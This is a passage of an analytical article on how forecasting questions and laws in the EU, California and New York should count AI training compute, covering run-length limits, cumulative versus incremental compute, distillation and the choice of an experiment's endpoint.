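If a run is shorter than the time limit T, the answer is its total compute, so the resolver only has to know that the run was short enough. For a longer run, the resolver also needs a record of compute over time. OpenAI Five ran for ten months and had used about 600 of its 800 petaflop/s-days by mid-December, five and a half months after it started, so its highest six-month total is at least 600. Assuming a steady rate would give only 480. If only days of training counted towards the limit, all 180 would fit within six months and the answer would be the full 820.

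Some bounds hold even without a log. Doubling the time limit can at most double the count, because any period of length 2T consists of two periods of length T. The whole of OpenAI Five fits within twelve months, so the six months with the highest count must contain at least 410 of the 820.

Limiting the count to a calendar year would be simpler, but the result would depend on the month a run started. OpenAI Five would count as somewhat more than 600 in 2018 and the rest in 2019, but the same run would count as 820 if it had started on 1 January. A rule that an experiment "may last no longer than six months" is worse, because it leaves unclear whether a longer run counts in part or not at all.

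### Why runs have a natural length

A fixed limit does little harm if developers have their own reasons to stop earlier. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that they do. A developer that waits before starting can get better chips and perhaps a bigger budget, but has less time left to train before a given date. Beyond some run length, the developer would do better to start later and train for less time.

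Suppose a developer buys its chips at time s and uses them until a date D. Let R be the computing speed it could afford at time zero, and let that speed grow at a continuous rate g. The run's total compute is then

C(s) = R × e^(gs) × (D − s).

Differentiating with respect to the starting time gives

dC/ds = R × e^(gs) × [g(D − s) − 1].

The derivative is zero when D − s = 1/g. If the planned run is longer than 1/g, the derivative is positive and a later start gives more compute. If it is shorter, a later start gives less. The run with the most compute by date D therefore lasts 1/g. For fourfold growth a year, g = ln 4 = 1.386, and the run lasts 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months.

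Total compute varies little for run lengths near the optimum. With fourfold growth, a run of six or twelve months gets 94% of the compute of the best run ending on the same date. A three-month run gets 67%, and a two-year run gets 47%. The argument is therefore good evidence against two-year runs but little help in deciding whether to expect six months or twelve.

The result also depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues calculated several cases using the growth rates they had in 2022 and added the 10.2-month case in May 2026.

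| What improves with time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

A developer that can add chips during a run can spend new money as it arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for a bigger budget. It still has a reason to wait for better algorithms if it has to choose its training method at the start. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The longest training run* objected that companies would move partly trained models to new hardware. The cases with added chips partly address this objection. Surgery is a bigger problem for the argument, because OpenAI changed the network itself during the run. Surgery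 had a drawback, though, because OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached when trained from scratch.

The shorter limits can also mislead for a question in FLOP, because a better algorithm makes each operation more useful but doesn't add operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. If that were the only reason to wait, the run with the most FLOP would last 2.5 years. Developers want good models more than FLOP records, so they will probably stop much sooner, but a company that mainly wanted the record would have less reason to.

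### How long real runs last

In 2025 Epoch AI updated the calculation, using algorithmic progress of threefold a year and hardware progress of 1.35-fold a year, or about fourfold combined. The resulting limit was 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch also found that training times for 38 of the largest language models since 2020 had grown 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

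Individual models give less reason to expect such long runs soon. Epoch AI lists the training times of six models above 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Published | Days of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

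These times hardly changed in two years, while compute rose about seventeenfold from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Runs mostly lengthened earlier, from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 64 for PaLM in 2022 and 95 for GPT-4. The list's newest model dates from July 2025, and the lengths of more recent record runs don't seem to be public. Epoch AI's wider database has a training time for only 558 of its 3,731 models. Nine-month runs in 2027 are therefore a possibility, not an established trend.

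Very long training runs have often used few chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, twice as long as Llama 3.1 405B, but used a tenth of the compute. DreamerV3, a game-playing system, took 272 days but used only 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The post *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory with past runs. The lengths of those runs are consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest, but the data do not support the theory's account of how researchers choose a length. In a reply, Epoch AI defends the argument as an upper bound on run length but accepts that developers also consider other things. That seems right, since with fourfold growth, developers who train for three months give up about a third of the compute they could have had by the same date. Something else must therefore make short runs attractive.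 Hardware failures, uncertainty about future progress and the option of renting more chips for a shorter time are plausible reasons.

### Six, twelve or twenty-four months

A fixed time limit can cut off part of a run or combine work that most people would call separate. The table applies three limits to OpenAI Five, to OpenAI Five and Rerun combined, and to DeepMind's work on Go (AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero). The first three results columns are in petaflop/s-days. The Go figures use publication dates because they are easier to find than training dates. The last column is for an endless programme whose compute use quadruples each year.

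| Limit | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five and Rerun | Go systems | Share of endless programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | at least 600 | at least 600 | 22 | 50% |
| 12 months | 820 | about 960 | 22 | 75% |
| 24 months | 820 | 970 | 33 | 94% |

All six of the large models above fit within the six-month limit, though Falcon-180B does so by only a few days. If runs became longer, the limit would exclude some of their compute. A steady run of 8.6 months would have 30% of its compute left out, and the record would appear to grow more slowly than it really did. Forecasters would then have to predict the length of the largest run as well as its size.

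With a twelve-month limit, a question about single runs would count OpenAI Five in full and leave room for the lengths that Epoch AI considers most economical. It would cut off a run at the top of Epoch AI's range, but a 14.2-month run that used compute at a steady rate would lose only about 15% of its total. The question would also need a rule about which jobs belong together. OpenAI Five and Rerun together took just over a year from start to finish, so a question that counts whole projects would include nearly all of both, even though OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch.

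A 24-month window is too long for most questions about current effort. It combines AlphaGo Lee, published in January 2016, with AlphaGo Zero, published 21 months later, which raises the total for Go by half. It also barely limits the total for a fast-growing programme, because it includes 94% of all the compute the programme has ever used. The longer window has some merit for questions that deliberately include development compute, because it can include a failed attempt from 18 months before the final run. But it would also count any other model the developer released in between.

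## Continued training and models built on earlier models

Models that a developer releases within a year or two of each other often share training, because the developer makes many of them by training an earlier model further. The new model starts with the earlier model's weights, which carry over the results of the earlier training. Resolution criteria therefore have to specify whether the new model's compute and cost include the earlier training.

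### A family tree of models

A base model and the models built from its weights form a family tree. The root is the base model, which the developer trained from random starting weights. Every other model starts as a copy of its parent and then gets further training.

A model's incremental training compute is the compute used to train it starting from its parent's weights. Its cumulative training compute also includes the incremental compute of every ancestor, back to and including the base model. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a base model. It fine-tunes one copy into a chat model and trains another to reason. It later trains the reasoning model further on mathematics.

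| Model | Parent | Incremental | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 100 | 100 |
| Chat | Base | 5 | 105 |
| Reasoning | Base | 30 | 130 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 10 | 140 |
| Sum | | 145 | 475 |

The developer's chips did 145 units of work, but the cumulative column adds up to 475 because it includes the base's 100 units four times and the reasoning model's 30 units twice. A sum of cumulative figures counts each stage of training once for the model it produced and once more for every descendant of that model. Adding up a company's models from a database of cumulative figures therefore overstates the total, and the error grows as the company releases more versions.

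Taking the largest cumulative figure avoids counting any ancestor twice, because the mathematics model's 140 units follow a single line of descent. This maximum is slightly below 145 because it leaves out the chat model, which is on a different branch.

Another advantage of cumulative compute is that a developer can't change it by dividing the work differently. If the developer had released the base model halfway through training and called the second half a new model, the largest incremental figure would have fallen from 100 to 50, but the final cumulative figures would have stayed the same. The drawback, as with Minerva, is that a trivial update to the record holder sets a new record.

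The tree also fails when a developer merges two models, for example by averaging their weights. If the developer merged the chat and reasoning models, adding their cumulative figures would give 235 units. The correct total is 135, because the base they share should be counted only once.

### The cost of DeepSeek-R1

The two counts can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of V3 and taught it to reason, mainly by reinforcement learning. The company reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3's pretraining and its extension to longer texts had already taken 2,783,000 chip-hours. R1's cumulative total is therefore 2.93 million chip-hours, or $5.86 million, about twenty times the reported cost.

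Even the $294,000 covers more than R1's own run. About 101,000 of the chip-hours went to R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained from the same base, and 5,000 to producing examples for fine-tuning. R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000. R1 has none of R1-Zero's weights, but it learned from some of R1-Zero's answers.

DeepSeek's own accounts therefore support three figures for the cost of R1: $82,000, $294,000 and $5.86 million. The $294,000 figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of turning V3 into R1, but a company without V3 could not have made R1 for that amount. Comparing $294,000 with the full training cost of an American model repeats the mistake people made about V3.

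Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts R1 and V3 as one model. It projects how many models with their own training run will pass various thresholds, and does not count later post-training as a separate run. This keeps dozens of fine-tuned variants out of the count. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of those variants matter in their own right, and R1, which moved the stock market, is arguably one of them.

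### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

Until recently, the choice between incremental and cumulative compute made little difference to the record. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. A derived model's cumulative compute was therefore about 1% more than its base model's.

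Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training, mainly to train models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%. The tenfold estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies between tests. The dollar amounts are also only illustrative, since Epoch AI's other work implies that GPT-4.5's final run cost about twice as much.

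Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower training compute, compared with GPT-4.5, to new post-training methods. It thinks OpenAI didn't apply these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which would have produced an even better model, because post-training a model of that size would have taken too long. The developer has to run the model through many practice tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and test its training recipe along the way. It also needs good tasks, which take time to design. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and chose to improve a smaller model as much as it could. These are inferences by outsiders, but they fit OpenAI's spending, which rose even as the final training run shrank.

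Forecasters who extended the earlier trend to GPT-5 would have been badly wrong about its compute. Each new whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that trend. This is also the threshold in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, which opened the month after GPT-5's release. More generally, the best models were often not the largest. By September 2025, most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the record for compute was growing about fivefold a year.

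If post-training compute keeps growing much faster than pretraining compute, it will eventually make up most of the total. Suppose post-training starts at 1 unit beside 100 units of pretraining and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites as one estimate. After eight months it reaches 100 units, and tripling it would double total compute from 200 units to 400. After a year it reaches 1,000 units, and tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI concluded that growth at this rate couldn't last much more than a year, and that total training compute would then start to rise again.

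Open developers' accounts show post-training taking a larger share of the chip-hours, though from different starting points.

| Model | Post-training's share of cumulative chip-hours |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), including R1-Zero | 5% |
| Olmo 3, larger reasoning model | 14% |

There seems to be no such breakdown for the leading companies' 2026 models. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described a reinforcement learning method that kept improving a model's performance "log-linearly" over long runs, meaning that each doubling of compute brings the same gain. A developer that wants steady progress therefore has to keep multiplying its spending.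 If other developers see similar results, the share will probably keep rising.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a model's cumulative compute is twice its incremental compute, even if it builds on only one earlier model. A reinforcement-learning run could then hold the record for incremental compute by itself. A question about "pretraining compute" would leave out half the total, and a question about the "largest training run" would be unclear about whether pretraining and reinforcement learning count as one run or two.

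### Distillation and synthetic data

A model can also benefit from an earlier one without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Synthetic data is the broader term for training material that a model generated, whether or not the developer wants the new model to resemble the old one. The R1-Zero answers used to train R1 are an example.

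There are three amounts of compute to consider: training the student, generating the data, and training the teacher in the first place. Suppose a student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher has 200 billion parameters, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and wrote 1 trillion of those tokens. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so

- training the student takes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,
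- writing the data takes 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The student's total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on its own, 1.6 × 10^24 with the writing included, and 5.16 × 10^25 with the teacher's training included as well. The largest total is 43 times the smallest.

Generating the data can take more compute than training the student on it. This is true for each token once the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Developers also discard much of what a teacher generates. If only one token in ten was good enough to keep, the teacher had to generate 10 trillion, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the compute for training the student.

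The case for including the teacher's training is that the student would be much worse without it. Epoch AI asks whether to include it for models like GPT-5 but leaves the question open. If the purpose is to measure everything that contributed to a model's abilities, the teacher's training should arguably count whether the developer copies the teacher's weights or extracts the same knowledge through its answers.

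Including the teacher's training compute in the student's total makes the totals nearly useless for a question about records. Every student would have a larger total than its teacher, so the smallest model in a company's range could hold the record. Ten students of a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would each include that same compute. DeepSeek-V3 would count its own pretraining twice if it inherited its teacher's cumulative total, because its post-training used answers from an R1 model that DeepSeek had built on V3's base. Web pages also now contain a lot of text by many different models, and nobody could trace all the compute used to train them.

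When a new model is trained on text written by an earlier "teacher" model, a reasonable compromise is to count the work of generating that text but not the teacher's training, because the developer generated the text for the new model. It is hard to find out how much of this work the developer did.

### The European Commission's rules

Legislators and regulators have had to answer the same questions. In 2024, Hooker criticized compute thresholds for lacking proper rules on how to count compute. The European Commission published many such rules in July 2025, in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks).

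The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As a general rule, the Commission includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. Discarded synthetic data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. When a model starts from existing weights or combines several sets of them, the total also includes the compute used to produce those weights, but the Commission's guidelines don't cover the case where the combined sets share an ancestor.

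The exclusions are just as important. Developers need not count:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- tests of the finished model that don't improve it;
- research that helps only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory projects and failed experiments;
- the training of a teacher used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers;
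- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

Under these rules, neither the sweep nor the abandoned attempt in the hypothetical 190-unit effort would count, because they contributed only lessons. At 7 × 10^22 FLOP per unit, the model's compute stays at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

The exclusion for teacher models creates an odd incentive. A developer that makes a small model by cutting down a large one and training it further must count all of the large model's compute, but if it trains the small model from scratch on the large one's answers, it counts only the part of that compute used to generate the answers. The two small models might be about equally capable, but their totals could differ by a factor of 30 or more.

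Under the guidelines, developers keep track of cumulative compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with pretraining and continues after release. The AI Act's recital is narrower, since it refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". So it is not entirely clear that improvements after release can push an old model over the threshold, though the Commission evidently thinks they can.

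Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes responsible for the modified model, as its "provider", if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. Training R1 took about 5% of the compute used to train V3, so a company that had done the same to another company's model would not have become a provider. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third.

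If the second company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, fixed limits replace the proportion. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Modifying a very large model can therefore give the company duties that it wouldn't have if the original's compute were known.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026. The guidelines' web page still had the original text in May 2026, so the counting rules don't seem to have changed.

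### California and New York

The American rules are much shorter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This cumulative total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The bill doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded outputs, merged weights or teacher models. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, showed the same wording in May 2026.

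Under the bill, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the specification. On the most natural reading, a small company that adds a little training to another company's huge model has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained an earlier incremental rule. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That limit is 30% of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's third, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27, so it would have become stricter relative to the size of the largest models as they grew.

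As first passed, before it changed in 2026, New York's RAISE Act applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The text from the New York State Senate also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as any supervised method of using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

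According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the cost threshold and the rule on distillation. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now matches California's almost word for word.

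The change greatly affects distilled models. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $5.3 million. The original Act would have covered a student model with the same budget and a frontier model as its teacher. The Act no longer covers that student, which would need about thirty times as much compute to qualify on its own.

### One model under each rule

The table shows how each item counts when a developer trains a large language model partly on data generated by one of its own older models.

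| Item | FLOP | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials and a failed run | 3 × 10^25 | No | Probably not |
| Training the older model | 5 × 10^25 | No | Probably not |
| Writing private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 |

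The model is far above the European threshold of 10^25 under any interpretation. In California and New York, the model's status depends on whether writing the data was part of "the original training run". A lawyer could argue either way, but a cautious developer would presumably assume it was.

Suppose a second company buys the weights and trains the model further with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In Europe, if the company knows how much compute the original model used, the limit is a third of that figure, or 3.5 × 10^25, and the company does not become a provider. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24, and the company does become one. In the two American states, the resulting model is a frontier model because its cumulative total is at least 1.15 × 10^26. But the second company is probably not a frontier developer, because it used only 2.5 × 10^25 itself.

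If the first developer had done that extra training, the model's total would have been the same, and all of it would have been the developer's own. The developer would then clearly have been a frontier developer in both states.

### Why a legal rule can make a poor resolution criterion

These definitions come from legal rules that assign duties to developers, who know the figures or can look them up. The definitions would be harder to apply for a resolver, who has to infer the figures from outside. They still appeal to question writers because lawyers and officials have already worked out the details.

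In the example, a question about whether a model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP "under the European guidelines" would resolve Yes only because of the compute used to generate synthetic data. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model how much text its developer generated and discarded. An outside estimate would probably cover only pretraining and perhaps reinforcement learning, which total 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and would wrongly lead to No.

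The laws require little disclosure that would help a resolver. In Europe, a developer whose model will cross the threshold has to send the Commission a compute estimate, to two significant figures, within two weeks. That estimate would be ideal evidence, but the guidelines don't have the developer publish it. California makes developers publish a report on each new frontier model, with items such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to include compute. New York's disclosure statement covers a company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The American rules offer a hint at most. If a company publishes a report that the law requires only for frontier models, the model probably used more than 10^26 operations, although a company might also publish one voluntarily for a model just below that threshold.

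A law can also tolerate errors that a forecasting question can't. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which in the example means anything from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is above the law's threshold of 10^25. The law also allows exceptions, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A forecasting question has no such flexibility, so if its threshold falls within the margin of error, every forecaster's score depends on which estimate the resolver accepts.

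Legal definitions can change while a question is open, so a question writer who wants to use one should copy its words into the criteria instead of referring to the law. For example, a question written in January 2026 about models that "qualify under the RAISE Act" would have stopped covering distilled models in March, when the definition changed. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update that state's definitions.

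Future revisions could be more useful to resolvers. The California Legislature told the department to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The Commission has a simpler measure for models without systemic risk, which counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For pretraining, an outsider can estimate this from parameters and tokens, using the guidelines' own formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This measure leaves out much of what a developer did, and it is uncertain whether the trial answers in reinforcement learning contribute "directly", but most of it can be checked.

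### Does the total measure capability?

All of these rules assume that more training compute generally means a more capable model. Hooker objects that the relationship is weak and changing. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters and used about five times as much training compute. GPT-5 is a more recent example of a model outperforming one trained with more compute, and distillation is meant to produce such models. Better data, better training methods and extra computation when a model answers a question can all improve results without raising training compute.

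Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that most of these comparisons are between models from different years or models made by different methods. Caputo (2025) argues that when developers relied on pretraining, scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what a new model could do from the resources that went into it. Epoch AI also finds compute a useful proxy because it correlates with scores on standard tests. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but prefers it for now because developers can estimate it easily and it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number.

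The reply works better for rough thresholds than for close comparisons, and the shift to reinforcement learning has weakened it. If tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining when pretraining was 100 times larger, then each added FLOP of post-training improved the model at least 100 times as much as an added FLOP of pretraining. A total that adds the two counts a FLOP of either kind the same. R1 gained its ability to reason from a stage that added about 5% to its cumulative compute.

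This distortion may be partly temporary. As developers expand reinforcement learning, each extra FLOP should improve capability less, and if the same relationship still holds when the two stages are equally large, a FLOP of either will improve capability by about the same amount. Total compute would then indicate capability better than it did in 2025, at least among models trained in similar ways.

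## Publication of principal results as the end of an experiment

A law can let a model's compute total grow for as long as its developer keeps training it, as the European guidelines do. But a forecasting question about the largest experiment by some date needs a final total for each experiment, so its writer has to pick a point after which further training doesn't count.

The endpoint separates an experiment's training from that of the next experiment and gives the experiment a date to compare with the question's deadline. Developers often finish training a model months before they tell anyone about it, so a question writer may want to use different events for these two purposes.

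### Six possible endpoints

Training software saves the model's weights at intervals. The developer tests several saved versions and chooses one, which isn't always the last. The developer then announces the model, releases it and perhaps publishes a paper. An organisation such as Epoch AI then adds the model to a database. The table lists these events in their usual order.

| Event | Can outsiders see it? | Does it happen once? | Lag behind training | Can the developer move it? |
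|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training step | Only if the developer gives the date | No, if updates continue | None | Yes, with one more update |
| Choice of final weights | Rarely | Once per version | Days to months | Yes, without anyone noticing |
| First public announcement | Yes | Yes | Usually months, but it can come before training ends | Very easily |
| Release | Yes | Not if it happens in stages | Usually months, sometimes never | Easy to delay, harder to bring forward |
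| Paper with the principal results | Yes | Yes, if the criteria define "principal" | From the day of release to a year or more, sometimes never | Easily |
| Database entry | Yes | Yes, though the database's editors can revise it | Longer than for the announcement | Not directly |

The choice of final weights is the best guide to which training counts, because later training did not affect those weights. However, outsiders seldom learn when the choice was made, so it is a poor way to date an experiment. The first public announcement, which the 2019 workshop used, is easy to date. But a company can announce a result with a single blog post, so it can move the date forward to beat a rival or delay the announcement.

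Release dates are harder to bring forward, because the model has to work, but they are easily delayed and can be unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra while it introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Such a release has at least two dates, one for the general public and one for the full set of capabilities.

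The date of a database entry depends on how quickly the database's staff work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoids this problem by using the publication date that Epoch AI records for the model, not the date Epoch AI added the entry.

### What counts as principal results

Resolution criteria that use "principal results" need to define it, because it is not a technical term in AI research. A workable definition is that the results are published when the developer first reports, in a public document, how a set of weights it describes as finished performed on the tests that support its main claim about the model.

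Under this definition, the document must come from the developer, so leaks and outside tests don't count. It must report a measurement, which rules out a launch date or a description of the design. The weights must be finished, which rules out progress reports. Only the first such document counts, so a longer paper a year later doesn't reopen the experiment.

Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI made several announcements about it. In August the company said it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities, and in September it said the model had reached that level. Both statements rest on tests of the model, but they explain OpenAI's caution and don't support a main claim about what the model achieves. Astra's experiment therefore ends when OpenAI publishes performance results for the finished model. By the same reasoning, OpenAI Five's experiment ended when it beat the world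 champions, not when it lost to professionals eight months earlier.

Interim results are harder to classify when they appear beside final ones. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented three language models. Two, Scout and Maverick, were finished, and anyone could download them that day. The third and largest, Behemoth, was "still training", but Meta reported that it already outperformed GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. Under the definition, the post ends the experiments for Scout and Maverick but not the one for Behemoth.

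The weak point of this definition is the "main claim". AlphaGo Zero's main claim was about playing Go, but a general-purpose language model comes with a table of dozens of scores, and the developer decides afterwards which to emphasise. Medical researchers commonly avoid this problem by registering a trial's main outcome before it starts, but AI developers rarely do anything similar. For general-purpose models, it is probably better to treat the first published table of test scores for the finished weights as the principal results, without identifying a main claim.

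### Closing an open-ended effort

The rule is most useful for a model that never stops training. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a year to train the same weights and publishes results for a finished version each year. If each experiment includes only the training since the last publication, five years of training count as five experiments of 100 units instead of one of 500. A resolver can find the publication dates in public documents and doesn't have to choose a time limit.

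If an experiment ends when its principal results are published, its size depends on how often the company publishes. A programme that uses 100 units of compute a year becomes a series of experiments of about 8 units each if the company publishes monthly, but a single experiment of 300 units if it publishes nothing for three years. A developer that wants a record can save up its results, and one that wants to stay under a threshold can publish more often. A question that counts cumulative compute avoids this problem, because publication is then used only to date each version.

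Ending an experiment at publication also excludes later routine improvements from its total, so forecasters can expect past records to change only when estimates are corrected. Without this endpoint, fine-tuning in 2026 could still change the size of a 2023 experiment.

### GPT-4 and the seven-month lag

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to the system card it published at the same time (a document about the model's risks and safety tests), training ended in August 2022. The announcement therefore came between six and a half and seven and a half months after the end of training.

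The meaning of "finished training" isn't entirely clear, because OpenAI continued to improve the model before the launch. The last change to the weights may have come well after August. But this hardly affects the compute, since post-training was still a tiny share of the total at the time.

If the record for completed runs grows by a factor g each year and developers publish each run L years after it ends, the published record today is the true record of L years ago. The true record is therefore larger by a factor of

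g^L.

With fourfold annual growth and a lag of seven months, this factor is 4^(7/12), or about 2.2. Sources differ somewhat on the growth rate. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives 4.2-fold a year since 2010, which implies a factor of 2.3. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that compares old forecasts with Epoch AI's data, gives 3.6-fold, which implies 2.1. Epoch AI's fivefold rate for leading language models implies 2.6.

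Records grow in jumps, whereas the formula assumes smooth growth. Suppose a developer completes a new record run once a year, each four times the size of the last, and publishes it seven months later. The published record is then correct for five months of the year and too low by a factor of four for the other seven. The formula's factor of 2.2 is the geometric average of this error over the year, but on the day a question closes, the published record is either correct or too low by the full factor of four.

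The lag also leaves developers less time to finish training. To count in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, a model has to be public by 31 May 2027. A developer that takes as long to release a model after training as OpenAI did with GPT-4 would have to finish training by the end of October 2026. A forecaster who considers only when someone will complete a run of 10^27 FLOP would then allow seven months too many for training.

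A constant lag doesn't affect the growth rate, because it moves the whole series by the same amount. A changing lag does. If the lag increases by D years over T years of data, the published record appears to grow by

g^(1 − D/T) a year.

Suppose developers took seven months to publish results at the start of a four-year period and nineteen months at the end. If experiments are dated by publication, actual growth of fourfold a year would look like 2.8-fold a year. Forecasters could easily mistake the effect of the growing delay for a slowdown in spending or a shortage of chips.

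### Cotra's choice of completed runs

In her 2020 forecasts of the most expensive training run, Ajeya Cotra dated runs by their completion. She expected a "non-trivial delay" between the first completed run of a given size and the first published one, and added, "my forecasts are about the former" (quoted in Hadshar).

Cotra made this choice because she was estimating when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world on a very large scale. A company that has completed a run of a certain size can evidently afford it, whether or not it publishes anything, so waiting for publication would only have delayed the evidence for her model.

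Whether a run counts at completion or at publication makes a large difference to the numbers. Cotra noted that reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending on the largest run to double about every six months, or grow fourfold a year. At that rate, with a lag between completion and publication as long as GPT-4's, the most expensive published run would have cost only about $450 million when the most expensive completed run reached $1 billion. Cotra also guessed that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar. With fourfold annual growth, that implies a lag of six to eighteen months, which is consistent with what OpenAI later disclosed about GPT-4.

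The disadvantage is that nobody outside the companies can check the answer. This matters little for a model input, which Cotra could estimate roughly, but much more for a question used to score forecasters.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and abandoned runs

Meta disclosed enough about Behemoth for outsiders to estimate its size. The model uses 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters for each token, and Meta described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion of them, pretraining took

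6 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

about a third more than the largest Llama 3 model. Meta also said that it used 32,000 chips, each performing 3.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the run would have taken about 48 days.

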